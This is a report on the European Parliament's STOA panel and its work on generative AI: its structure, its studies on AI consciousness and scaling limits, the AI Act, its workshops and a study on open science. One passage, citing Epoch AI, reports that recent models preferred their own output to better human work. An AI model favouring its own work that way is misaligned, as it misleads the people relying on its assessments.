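# STOA's work on generative AI and ChatGPT since 2023

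## What STOA is and how it advises the European Parliament

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) is the European Parliament's body for technology assessment, which is the study of a technology's likely effects on society and the policy options available. The initials come from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit on the panel and choose its subjects, while Parliament staff and outside researchers do most of the writing.

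Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, STOA has published short papers and held workshops on generative AI. In 2023 Parliament was amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to cover the models behind such products. In *Linking tech, science & policy*, a post on the blog of Parliament's research service, Filote and Furman (2024) wrote that the panel "played a crucial role in shaping the European Union's AI regulation". How far that claim is justified depends partly on the panel's powers.

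### Members and staff

Parliament launched STOA in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot and made it permanent in 1988, on condition that it serve every standing committee. It has grown since. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by the network of bodies that do this work for parliaments, records an increase in 2015 from 15 Members out of six committees to 24 out of eight. STOA's *History and mission* page gives 27 Members, whom eleven committees nominate: agriculture, culture and education, employment, environment and public health, internal market, international trade, industry and research, legal affairs, civil liberties, regional development, and transport. (A directory entry last modified in June 2026, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, has 28 Members and twelve committees, so the panel may recently have gained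 a seat.)

The internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led Parliament's work on the AI Act, and some STOA panel members sat on these committees, which drafted Parliament's amendments. They were a minority of the panel: at the end of 2021, three members came from the internal market committee and one from civil liberties, compared with six from the industry and research committee.

Members serve renewable terms of two and a half years. They elect a Chair and two Vice-Chairs, who form the Bureau together with the Vice-President of Parliament responsible for STOA. In October 2024 the panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) who had been Chair since March 2022. Lina Gálvez, a Spanish Social Democrat, and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, became Vice-Chairs. The Vice-President responsible for STOA is Victor Negrescu, a Romanian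 Social Democrat. The panel's meetings are public and any MEP may attend, but only panel members vote.

The Scientific Foresight Unit does STOA's daily work. It is part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), Parliament's in-house research department, and combines the panel's secretariat, a foresight service and the European Science-Media Hub, which publishes articles and interviews for journalists and the public. STOA's annual report for 2021 (STOA, 2022) lists six people working under the head of unit at the end of that year, excluding assistants and the media hub. STOA had up to €650,000 to spend that year and committed €428,120.

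### From proposal to publication

Any MEP or body of Parliament can propose a project. The Bureau usually makes a recommendation and the panel decides. EPTA's table lists the four criteria in STOA's rules: relevance to Parliament's work, scientific and technological interest, strategic importance and fit with the panel's priorities, and the availability of scientific evidence. The panel may accept, modify or reject a proposal, or merge it with another. On 18 January 2024, for example, it discussed and approved a foresight study on the EU's next research programme, proposed by the Italian Social Democrat Patrizia Toia (STOA, 2024). The minutes list ten panel members as taking part. Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence requested a 2021 study of the technologies likely to shape the battlefield of 2040.

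The later stages are easiest to follow in a study of deepfakes, realistic videos in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never did. The study is also among STOA's pre-ChatGPT work most closely related to generative AI. The project began in November 2020 under Eva Kaili, then the panel's Chair, and panel member Ivo Hristov. The European Technology Assessment Group, a consortium coordinated by the German institute ITAS, did the research. According to ITAS's *Policy advice to the European Parliament* (2023), the institute has advised STOA as the group's coordinator since 2005, and the group has since won another framework contract.

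The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while the deepfake project was under way. The study's policy options addressed that proposal, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) and existing data protection law. STOA published the study in July 2021, eight months after work began, with a four-page summary of the options. The panel heard a presentation of the study on 15 October.

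The panel sometimes hears a presentation of a study before its release. For example, the consultancy CSES was due to present a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses on 26 November 2026, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026).

In 2023 an open dispute arose over what Members may do between a study's presentation and its publication. Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023) followed the case, which concerned a study of pharmaceutical innovation and access to medicines. The panel heard the study presented on 19 October. It went online on 27 October and disappeared three days later. Ehler and Pernille Weiss, another EPP member of the panel, had sent the researchers questions, mostly about method. Weiss was also one of the MEPs steering the reform of EU pharmaceutical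 law through Parliament. The industry's European federation had also sent comments, which the secretariat had forwarded to the researchers.

The secretariat said the study had gone online because of a clerical error, before the researchers had answered the questions, and republished it on 23 November with a question-and-answer section. Other panel members replied that the rules allowed the panel to withhold a study for outside peer review, which nobody had requested. The Portuguese Social Democrat Maria Manuel Leitão Marques warned of "a dangerous loophole" if any Member could delay a study whose conclusions they disliked. In January 2024 the panel endorsed guidelines for conducting and publishing studies. Science|Business reported no change to the text other than the added section, so the affair is poor evidence that politicians rewrite STOA's findings, though it is better evidence that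 they can delay them.

### Studies, notes and workshops

The study is STOA's most substantial product. It explains its method, reports findings and assesses several courses of action. STOA published 21 studies in 2021. A good study can give a committee options already worked out against the text of a bill, as the deepfake study did. Studies do not represent Parliament's official position, and a standard disclaimer makes the authors solely responsible for the content. They are also slow to produce, which matters a good deal with a technology that can change within months.

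A "What if" note is much shorter. The Scientific Foresight Unit has published these two-page papers since 2015, each on a single trend. The first part describes the trend, the second its possible effects, and the third, labelled "anticipatory law-making", what legislators might do in advance. STOA's dedicated notes on ChatGPT and its successors take this form. Two pages can alert an MEP to a problem and sketch some responses, but they leave little room to compare them.

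STOA's workshops bring MEPs together with researchers, officials and interest groups, in person or online. On 23 March 2021 STOA held one online with three EU-funded research projects on the ethics of new technologies. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, presented the Commission's coming plans for AI about a month before it proposed the AI Act, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the keynote speech. Such workshops give MEPs early information and a chance to ask questions, but the outcome depends on who is invited, and no one has to review the speakers' claims.

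Committees do not have to follow STOA's advice, or even read it. The panel cannot table amendments to bills, though its members can do so in their own committees. This makes STOA's influence hard to trace. STOA acknowledged the difficulty in its 2017 entry in EPTA's table, explaining that legislation seldom quotes studies and that policymakers draw on many sources. It described an objective measure of impact as a goal for the future. In 2014, STOA surveyed its 15 panel members and a sample of Parliament staff, and found that MEPs regarded it as credible. They also saw room for better information and formats, and for more promotion among MEPs outside the panel.

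### Who else writes on AI for Parliament

Readers often mistakenly credit STOA with papers from elsewhere in Parliament, because several services publish under the EPRS name and on the same blog, and STOA circulates their work along with its own. STOA's *AI Repository* (2022), a list of publications and events, includes both STOA studies and papers by other EPRS units, and labels each one. The November 2021 briefing on the AI Act, for example, has the label of the Members' Research Service.

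The Members' Research Service briefs MEPs on current legislation and parliamentary business, and it does not work for STOA. Niestadt (2022), a typical product, covers Parliament's special committee on AI and was written for the committee's vote on its final report. The service also produced a March 2023 note on general-purpose AI that is easy to mistake for STOA's.

The policy departments are outside EPRS and serve particular committees. The Legal Affairs Committee asked one of them for a technical account of how generative AI depends on copyright-protected training data, and the department commissioned *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright* (Brando, 2025) from an outside expert. The title page usually shows whether a paper comes from STOA, since STOA papers name the panel or the "Scientific Foresight Unit (STOA)" there.

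### Generative AI, language models and general-purpose AI

Generative AI uses patterns learned from large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request, or prompt. The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, gives a similar definition in *AI in science* (2023), a survey of its grant holders.

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train it on a huge body of text to predict the next piece, typically a word or part of one. To answer a question, the model predicts the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

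Researchers at Stanford University introduced the broader term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The same model may be used in a chatbot, a translation service and a tool for sorting job applications. This raised a difficulty for the AI Act, because the Commission's proposal graded AI systems mainly by their intended use, and the developer of a foundation model may not know how customers will use it.

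Parliament's 2023 text used the term "foundation model". The final law uses "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The two terms largely overlap. Both differ from generative AI, since a program that can only compose music is generative but not general-purpose.

### How an EU law passes

The Commission drafts a law and sends it to Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Parliament and the Council each work out their own position. In Parliament, a lead committee, or sometimes two together, appoints rapporteurs to draft amendments. The committee votes on these, and the full Parliament confirms or changes the result. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must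 both approve.

The Council agreed its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Advice can have the most influence before Parliament's vote, while Members are still writing amendments, because afterwards the negotiators are mostly working out compromises between existing texts.

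ChatGPT appeared six and a half months before the vote. If STOA had begun a full study that day and worked at the pace of the deepfake project, it would have published after the vote. It could have prepared a two-page note or a workshop in time, or drawn on anything useful in its existing studies.

### STOA's AI work up to 2022

STOA's repository of AI studies goes back to a 2016 study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, such as robots, in which software controls physical equipment. STOA published studies of algorithmic decision-making and disinformation in 2019, and that December it launched a Centre for AI to bring together its work in the field. Studies of data protection, AI ethics, deepfakes and biometric identification followed in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 it published one study on the draft AI Act and another on AI's convergence with communication technologies. *STOA study on the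 ethical and societal challenges* (García Higuera, 2022) introduced the latter to readers of the EPRS blog. *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), an introductory study published in June 2020 by a member of the Scientific Foresight Unit, was the broadest. It divided the field into hand-written rules, systems that learn from data, and speculative future AI, and set out more than 100 possible measures in policy, technology and society. Its first key message was that the term "AI" had become an obstacle to productive debate. Much of the study holds up well, but it classed all existing AI as "narrow", meaning intelligent only in specific tasks, and treated anything general as speculative. Three years later, Parliament had to regulate models that fit neither class, because they could write, translate and program tolerably well without being general intelligences. The study's glossary has an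 entry for generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for producing realistic content, but none for language models.

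## What STOA's papers on generative AI argue

Boucher's 2020 glossary had no entry for language models, but two STOA texts covered them in October 2023. One is a "What if" note on whether generative AI could become conscious. The other is a chapter in a joint report by parliamentary technology assessment bodies, and covers issues such as jobs, elections and copyright. In November 2025, STOA published another note on whether the technology was nearing its limits.

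### Consciousness and crowds

*What if generative artificial intelligence became conscious?* (García Higuera, 2023) begins with neural networks, which underlie ChatGPT. A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, that pass signals to one another. Each connection has a weight that sets the strength of the signal passed on. Training adjusts these weights according to the quality of the overall results, without anyone writing rules for the network to follow. The results remain somewhat unpredictable. Behaviour of the whole that nobody designed into the parts is "emergent".

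García Higuera then argues that consciousness can "spark" in a colony of cells once it is big enough, as in the human brain. Ant colonies and beehives are also networks of simple members that show emergent behaviour, but their consciousness seems very limited, perhaps because the insects interact so little. People communicate far better, thanks to language, so a human society resembles a neural network more closely than an anthill does. Such a society can build a civilisation out of shared knowledge, but it does not seem to be conscious.

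The sociologist Émile Durkheim used the term "collective consciousness" for the beliefs and sentiments common to a society's average members. Generative AI usually learns from material on the internet, so García Higuera expects it to reflect the collective consciousness of the society that produced the material. This would not necessarily make it wise, since a mob will do things that most of its members would never do alone. A conscious AI might pursue something as trivial as more "likes" on Twitter and fuel populism in doing so.

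The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that sentient machines with a command of language could destroy meaningful conversation, and democracy with it. García Higuera replies that people can control a single computer, then asks whether many linked computers could act as a neural network and develop a separate consciousness in the cloud. García Higuera cautiously concludes that they could not, because linked computers can hold different data and follow rules imposed on the network from above, which makes them more like a society than a brain. This should leave generative AI "far from individual consciousness", but it could still behave like a mob, because false and biased information can feed back through it and grow.

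The weakest step in this argument is from emergent behaviour to consciousness, and García Higuera's own examples count against it. Ant colonies show emergent behaviour but hardly any consciousness. Human societies are large and richly connected, but they do not seem conscious either. So emergence, size and good communication are not enough for consciousness, and García Higuera names no other requirement.

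Two months earlier, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) had taken a more careful approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They took several scientific theories of consciousness and worked out what features a system should have if each theory is right. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a workspace of limited capacity makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so an assessor would look for such a workspace in an AI system's design. Butlin, Long and colleagues judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features on their list. They had to assume that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, which some philosophers deny. If they are even roughly right, consciousness depends on how a system's parts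 work together, and we can learn very little about it by counting neurons, ants or computers.

The comparison between linked computers and societies has a different problem. García Higuera separates brains from societies by noting that neurons are not conscious and people are. Computers are not conscious either, so on the one property at issue they belong with the neurons. Their separate data and rules may make the network easier to steer, but that has no clear bearing on whether it could be conscious. (The line between one computer and many is also hard to draw, since a large model already runs across many processors.)

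The comparison to a mirror is more accurate, because Durkheim's term refers to shared beliefs, which a model can reproduce without having any experience. The reflection is selective, though, because some groups write far more of the internet than others, and developers filter the data and train the model further before releasing it.

García Higuera's practical advice is to tie the regulation of AI closely to data governance and liability. This is sensible whether or not a machine can be conscious, but it is very general. The note contains no proposed amendment to the AI Act and no mention of the obligations for foundation models that Parliament had voted for four months earlier.

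### Members' answers and experts' proposals

Almost the same sentence on data and liability appears in STOA's chapter of EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the network presented in Barcelona on 9 October. EPTA had sent parliaments six questions for their members. STOA printed replies to five of the questions from "some of our Members", without names or numbers, so the replies cannot be taken as the view of the whole panel.

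When asked what first came to mind, some respondents gave technical terms such as "foundation models", and one described "a fear of being trapped in a world of illusions". On democracy, they expected large amounts of fake news and personalised messages that could sway elections or keep voters at home. They also saw some uses, such as explaining complicated political issues or finding patterns in government data. The answers on work contradict each other, and STOA did not reconcile them. In one, blue-collar jobs become "far more lucrative" while white-collar work needs fewer people; in another, lower-skilled jobs are still the most exposed to automation.

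The most specific request was for practical training. One reply asked for staff to learn to use generative AI tools, and even to design them, so that they could experience the effects "first-hand not only through reports". Members also wanted a basic understanding of how developers train the models, as well as workshops, briefings and demonstrations. The Danish Board of Technology, which interviewed Danish MPs for the same publication, found that the MPs did not distinguish generative AI from other kinds. STOA's respondents mostly did, which suggests that STOA heard from Members who already followed the subject.

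STOA lists many risks. Language models can discriminate, use toxic language, expose personal data, state falsehoods and make disinformation campaigns more effective. People may overestimate them and rely on them where it is unsafe. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could write convincing text that was subtly false, and it had become better at giving illicit advice. STOA also raised questions about copyright, the creative industries, schools, jobs and who is liable for damage. It did not estimate how likely or serious any of these harms were, so a committee that had time for only two or three would have had to rank them itself. The survey evidence was also thin, because no Eurobarometer poll on generative AI existed. STOA relied instead on one about digital technology in general and a 2020 survey of businesses, which predates ChatGPT.

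The chapter is more definite on industrial policy. STOA called for enough computing capacity for European researchers to develop large language models, including models for languages that existing AI serves poorly. It argued that European models would make the EU less dependent on outside suppliers. The chapter has no figures for the computing power or money this would take, and no explanation of how European developers would keep up with much richer American ones.

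Its most useful pages for a legislator concern the AI Act. Scientists had warned that classifying AI systems' risk by their intended purpose left a loophole for models without one. STOA set out several proposed remedies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with risks from advanced AI, wanted general-purpose AI brought within the Act. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for it, with its own obligations and a system for monitoring systemic risk like the one in the Digital Services Act. Hacker, Engel and Mauer preferred to focus on specific high-risk applications, with duties on transparency, risk management and non-discrimination, and to extend the Digital Services Act's content moderation rules to these models. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop stressed the long chain of companies between a model and its users, the position of open-source developers, and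 the need to adapt enforcement to different business models. Engler and Renda wanted to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general-purpose models that they can access only through the developer's online interface. They favoured soft commitments for the models' developers, such as a voluntary code of conduct.

These proposals differ on who should carry the burden. A developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while a customer who reaches it through an interface can check little of that. But the harm depends a great deal on the use, and heavy duties on every model would also fall on those that people use only for harmless things. STOA did not weigh these points. It explained that it can outline options "from a technical perspective" and that Members may consider other things as well. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the chapter has no technical comparison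 either, for example of which duties a regulator could check. The chapter also dates the Council's position on the Act to December 2021, a year too early.

### Elections and in-house tests

STOA noted in its chapter of EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) that deepfakes had appeared in recent campaigns in Slovakia and Poland, and that generative AI might help spread rumours that deter people from voting. Around the European elections of June 2024, however, observers detected no major disruptive manipulation, although they saw more attempts. This is evidence against the more alarming forecasts of 2023, at least for that election. EPTA's members thought it too early to call the fears exaggerated, since AI-generated material also circulates in closed chats, where researchers can hardly measure it.

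Parliament's research service (EPRS) had meanwhile gained some of the first-hand experience that Members had asked for. In an internal project that reported in June 2024, its staff tried out two summarising tools from the Commission, chat tools under development at Parliament and at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and public products including Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. They tested the tools on tasks that parliamentary analysts do: summarising reports, answering research questions, compiling bibliographies, and some translation and editing.

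STOA described the results as very encouraging overall and said the tools could save substantial time. But every tool sometimes gave wrong or incomplete answers convincingly, and some listed academic papers that do not exist. The tools struggled with long or complex documents and with charts, and their translations into languages such as Estonian and Finnish contained mistakes. The testers filled in grids to compare the tools, but STOA published no scores, so readers cannot tell how often the errors occurred. Any error rates would now be out of date, because the models were of the GPT-4 generation or older.

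STOA wrote that updates usually reduced errors considerably. But because of how generative AI works, it said, the risk of errors "is not expected to disappear", and people would probably have to keep checking the output.

### Whether scale can cure the errors

Kemp (2025), in *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*, gives reasons for that expectation. A generative model is essentially a map of statistical relationships between tokens, the small units into which software divides text, images or music. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and almost no built-in assumptions about what form the relationships take. This allows it to find very subtle patterns, but it can also mistake noise in the training data for a pattern and produce bizarre results when given input unlike that data. Reading every parameter would not reveal why the model gave a particular answer,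 which makes it hard for a human supervisor to trust the result.

Both faults come from the design, so Kemp doubts that more data and computing power will remove them. Kemp also points out that scaling uses ever more energy. Optimists, as Kemp describes them, expect accuracy to come from scale combined with external checks and corrections by people or machines. Pessimists reply that progress on these faults is slowing.

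The argument about design is sound, but it establishes only that such a model can always make a mistake. It doesn't establish a minimum error rate, and a system that errs rarely enough is adequate for many purposes. The slowdown would matter more, but Kemp offers no measurements of it.

Kemp's remedy is "hybrid" AI, which combines learned patterns with explicit models of reasoning and of the world. Neuro-symbolic systems, such as one from IBM, add rules of logic to pattern recognition. Embodied AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, as in Meta's Habitat. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R have separate modules for memory, planning and other human mental processes. World-model systems such as DeepMind's MuZero learn to predict how their environment will respond and use the predictions to plan. Kemp also recommends AI for a single domain, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold2,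 which uses built-in knowledge of the field to predict the shapes of proteins.

These approaches have less in common than the label implies. Kemp says explicit representations let people inspect a system's reasoning. This is true of logical rules, but MuZero learns its model of the world from experience and stores it in a neural network, where it is about as opaque as a language model. The note does not compare the performance of any of these systems with that of language models on the same task. Kemp hopes these approaches will give Europe an advantage, but it is not obvious why they would, since IBM and Meta are American and DeepMind belongs to Google.

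Kemp's main example in criticising EU funding is GenAI4EU, a €700 million programme to bring generative AI into Europe's strategic sectors. Most of its calls for projects fund sector-specific applications or the data and computing power the technology needs. Kemp would direct more money to research on the alternatives and to domain-specific AI, through existing programmes and the EU's next long-term budget. This is in tension with STOA's 2023 advice to make computing capacity for language models a priority. The EU could fund both, but neither text contains a suggested split.

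Later developments are strong evidence against the idea that generative AI was about to stall. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. A month before Kemp's note, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort.

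The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

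The proof supports only part of Kemp's thesis about hybrid AI. Lean applies explicit rules and rejects any step that does not follow, however plausible it looks. It therefore provided the kind of reality check Kemp wanted, allowing people to rely on a result from a language model that can still make things up. But the ideas came from a general-purpose language model and the mathematician guiding it, not from Lean. The optimists Kemp describes had been counting on this combination of a powerful model and an external check. The proof is therefore a good reason to fund checkers, but it gives little reason to move money to cognitive architectures.

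Kemp's doubts have more force for most other work, which has no equivalent of Lean. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. So a person still has to find the faults. But these faults look more like poor judgement than noise mistaken for a pattern, and it is not clear that built-in rules of logic would fix them.

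### Electricity, lawmaking and science

STOA's more recent work takes up narrower questions. Vale (2026), in *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, examines the resource problem that Kemp raised. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity and over 20% of Ireland's, and their consumption is growing by 12% a year. Solar power is abundant in orbit, but even a mildly optimistic estimate puts the near-future cost at about three times the cost on the ground. A one-gigawatt centre could weigh over 10,000 tons, more than three times the mass of everything launched in 2025. Vale is cautious about the demand forecasts behind the idea, since investment in AI may be a bubble and models with different computing needs may replace language models.

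STOA discussed Parliament's own use of AI again in *eTools for regulatory simplification and consistency* (2026), a full study of software that supports lawmaking. The research team mapped 29 tools and examined 11 uses in detail, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Study examines digital tools to support legislative work in European countries*.

Another full study concerns generative AI in the exchange of scientific knowledge. Its coordinator, Julia Priess-Buchheit of Kiel University, was due to present it to the panel on 9 July 2026, with publication planned for August. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026), she named unequal access as the biggest gap. AI can translate and summarise research for everyone, she argued, but the skills and infrastructure to verify the output may stay concentrated in a few places. She worried more about plausible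 information that nobody can verify than about obvious falsehoods. She proposed that researchers disclose the data, methods and tools behind a result and who is responsible for it, so that others can trace how the researchers reached it.

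## STOA's workshops and media work on generative AI

Some Members whose answers STOA published in October 2023 had asked for workshops and briefings on generative AI. STOA held a workshop on the subject on 7 November 2023 and another, on generative AI in science, in April 2025. Its European Science-Media Hub has also interviewed researchers, trained journalists and analysed news coverage of the technology.

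### The 2023 workshop and the AI Act

Ivars Ijabs, a Vice-Chair of STOA, opened and closed the first workshop. He argued that Europe had potentially missed out on the technological revolution of recent decades and needed to take an active part in this one to stay prosperous and competitive. García Higuera (2023) summarised the discussion for the EPRS blog in *Generative AI*, mostly without attributing points to individual panellists.

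Jan Hajič, a computational linguist from Prague, introduced the technology panel. He described the progression from single-task programs, through machine-learning systems for speech recognition, to the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Two other panellists, Andrejs Vasiļjevs of the Latvian company Tilde and François Yvon of the French research centre CNRS, also specialised in language technology. This probably explains the panel's interest in translation and in "digital language equality", the aim that speakers of every European language should have equally good tools. Far less text exists online in Latvian than in English, so a model trained on web pages has much less Latvian to learn from. The panel linked the problem to training techniques and to access to data and computing infrastructure, as STOA's EPTA chapter had a month earlier.

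Yordanka Ivanova, a Commission official who sat on both panels, made the most specific contribution on the law. Ivanova said that lasting legislation needs clear definitions, but that these are not always possible for a technology as new as generative AI. A system like ChatGPT was also hard to classify because people can use it for both low-risk and high-risk purposes. The Council wanted to require providers to give users the information needed to identify the level of risk. In the drafts, a "user" was typically an organisation deploying the system, such as an employer sorting job applications. Parliament focused its draft on the design and implementation of foundation models and sought an approach that countries outside the EU could share.

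The difference matters to an employer whose tool for sorting job applications marks down applicants with foreign names. Under the Council's approach, as Ivanova described it, the employer might learn of the fault from the provider and decide not to use the tool, but could hardly retrain the model. Under Parliament's approach, the developer would have to look for such faults earlier, when it can still correct them, but it might not anticipate the model's use in recruitment. A law can contain both duties. Ivanova thought the institutions could reconcile their positions by the end of the year, and they reached a deal a month later.

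Ana García Robles of the Big Data Value Association, an industry body, introduced the second panel, on social and ethical effects. The other speakers were Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The panel said the opportunities for European industry included new jobs, and called for investment in research. It also wanted legislators to require independent audits and enforce the rules. In the summary, García Higuera does not explain who would carry out the audits or what access the auditors would have. Those details matter because an auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot will learn little about its training data.

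STOA's *Generative AI* (2023), the event's programme, lists nobody from OpenAI, Google or any other developer of the largest models. It also lists no authors, publishers or trade unions, although copyright and jobs both came up. Neither of the MEPs leading Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act is listed, so a Commission official had to explain Parliament's position at a Parliament event. MEPs attending could therefore ask researchers how the models work, but could not ask a large developer which safety tests it already ran or what new duties would cost.

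### Generative AI in science

*Generative AI in science* (2025), the European Science-Media Hub's background article for STOA's workshop of 29 April 2025, gives the example of a 2024 paper in an Elsevier journal that began with the words "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal later retracted the paper because the authors had not disclosed their use of AI.

In the programme, *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025), STOA looked beyond careless authors and described how the problem could reinforce itself. Researchers were already publishing more and more papers before ChatGPT, and language models make papers easier to write. Eventually there could be too many for people to follow, so researchers would depend on AI for summaries and perhaps for peer review, the checking of papers by other experts. The same could happen to grant applications and their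 evaluation. AI systems would then exchange text with one another in place of a live scientific dialogue. Each step is plausible, but STOA gave no figures for how far any had gone.

STOA cited the latest Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Physics as proof of AI's value to science. Neither prize was for a language model, the kind of AI in STOA's main example of the dangers. STOA also expected that open use of AI could help researchers keep up with their field and work across disciplines.

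The keynote speakers had practical experience of these benefits. In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2025), Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen described Visipedia, a long-running project to capture and share visual expertise, which has worked with the nature apps Merlin Bird ID and iNaturalist. Sonia Contera, a physicist at Oxford, had begun trying generative models in materials research, but she told the Hub that AI dates from the 1950s and that the main change in recent years was better computers.

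The first panel dealt mainly with European competitiveness. Maria Cristina Russo of the Commission described plans to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI, as García Higuera (2025) reported in *Generative AI and scientific development*. The report says €20 million of this was for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, but the Commission had announced €20 billion. Francesca Campolongo of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, said the EU was at the forefront of AI research but did not turn enough of it into innovation. García Robles, who had also spoken in 2023, asked for attention to small companies as well as large ones.

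The second panel was more worried about how researchers would use the technology. The team that later wrote STOA's study of the subject analysed the recording in a *STOA Workshop Summary*. According to the summary, the research-integrity specialist Lex Bouter, the psychologist Wijnand IJsselsteijn and Belongie worried that people would lose trust in scientific texts of unclear origin. IJsselsteijn and the computer scientist Sebastián Ventura feared that scientific language and argument would become more uniform, leaving less room for dissent. The summary also lists concerns about faster publication, with less time for criticism, and uncertainty about when researchers may use AI to write papers, review them or apply for grants.

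The speakers differed on remedies, though they do not seem to have clashed openly. Ventura thought AI itself could help to detect and tackle abuses. The Portuguese MEP Ana Vasconcelos questioned how reliably anyone could tell whether AI had manipulated a publication. Anita de Waard, a vice-president of Elsevier, wanted universities and companies to work together on trust and reproducibility. Elizabeth Gadd of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment wanted better ways to evaluate research.

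Gadd's proposal comes closest to addressing the cause. STOA said that the flood of papers began before generative AI, which suggests that researchers already had strong reasons to publish too much. A detector may catch some machine-written papers, but it doesn't change those reasons. It could also wrongly flag honest authors' work, so Vasconcelos's doubt about reliability is serious.

STOA Vice-Chair Lina Gálvez closed the workshop by announcing a study of open science and the effects of generative AI on scientific exchange. She said that the Commission and its Joint Research Centre were already promoting the use of AI in science, and that STOA would complement their work.

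### The study on open science

Open science means making research papers, data and methods freely available for others to check and reuse. It is unclear whether the study came out in August 2026 as planned, but the team's working papers and the Hub's interview with its coordinator, Julia Priess-Buchheit, outline the method and some of the findings.

The research plan, *Open Science and the Effects of Generative AI in Scientific Exchange*, describes an exploratory foresight study, which would construct several possible futures and identify the risks and choices each would bring. The team would first review EU policies, STOA workshop transcripts and other documents from 2019 to 2025. Five to eight participants would then spend a day building scenarios and assessing them under seven headings: social, technological, economic, environmental, political and legal, ethical, and demographic. Finally,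 the team would draw up a risk register and policy options for Parliament's industry, internal market and culture committees.

This is a reasonable way to find problems that a committee might overlook, but it cannot show how common they are. For example, speakers at the April workshop suggested that AI was making scientific writing more uniform, and the team added this to its list of challenges. Researchers could test the claim by comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, but the plan does not include this comparison. With so few participants, the results could also depend heavily on who is invited.

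Twelve experts contributed to a separate collection of scenarios for the mid-2030s. In the scenario on quality control, Priess Buchheit, Marušić and colleagues imagine that researchers place their data, code, methods and interpretation in an open repository instead of submitting a finished manuscript to a journal. Certified AI systems check the statistics, documentation and reproducibility, and publish a diagnostic report. Human reviewers then judge the interpretation, ethics and value to society. They usually sign their reviews and can update them as the research develops.

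The scenario gives AI the checks that are easiest to automate and leaves the final judgement to people. But it may increase reviewers' work, since they would have to read the AI report and a larger body of material, and return to it after each update. Signed reviews make reviewers accountable, though a young researcher may hesitate to sign a criticism of a senior colleague. The choice of who certifies the AI systems would also matter a great deal, because a fault in a widely used one would affect thousands of papers at once.

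The gap that most concerned Priess-Buchheit was unequal access, one of the study's five priority risks. As a remedy, she proposed to the European Science-Media Hub "open capacity, not only open information", which would include skills, multilingual support and verification tools. She said researchers need critical reasoning, an understanding of method and deep knowledge of their subject, or they will miss errors in a fluent answer. She also argued that without public rules, various actors would in effect write their own. These priorities are sensible but broad, and a committee would still need to know which measures to fund first.

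Priess-Buchheit also gave a ten-minute talk on AI at a STOA workshop on research integrity on 10 June 2026. The workshop programme, *The future of European research*, puts AI alongside pressures such as social media, the volume of publications and threats to academic freedom.

### What the Hub found in the news

The European Science-Media Hub works with the Joint Research Centre on automated analyses of news coverage. Their first on generative AI was *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Science Communication* (2024). They searched 581 mainstream online news outlets in all 27 member states for articles published between 1 January 2023 and 10 February 2024. Only four articles mentioned both generative AI and science communication. The analysts suggested that journalists might be writing "AI" when they meant generative AI.

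They therefore widened the search to AI and science, which produced 11,790 articles. Software converted the headlines into numerical representations of their meaning so that it could compare them across languages. It sorted 6,087 of them into groups. ChatGPT was among the most frequent keywords in six groups. Other common subjects were artists' opposition to AI, medical imaging and the search for extraterrestrial life.

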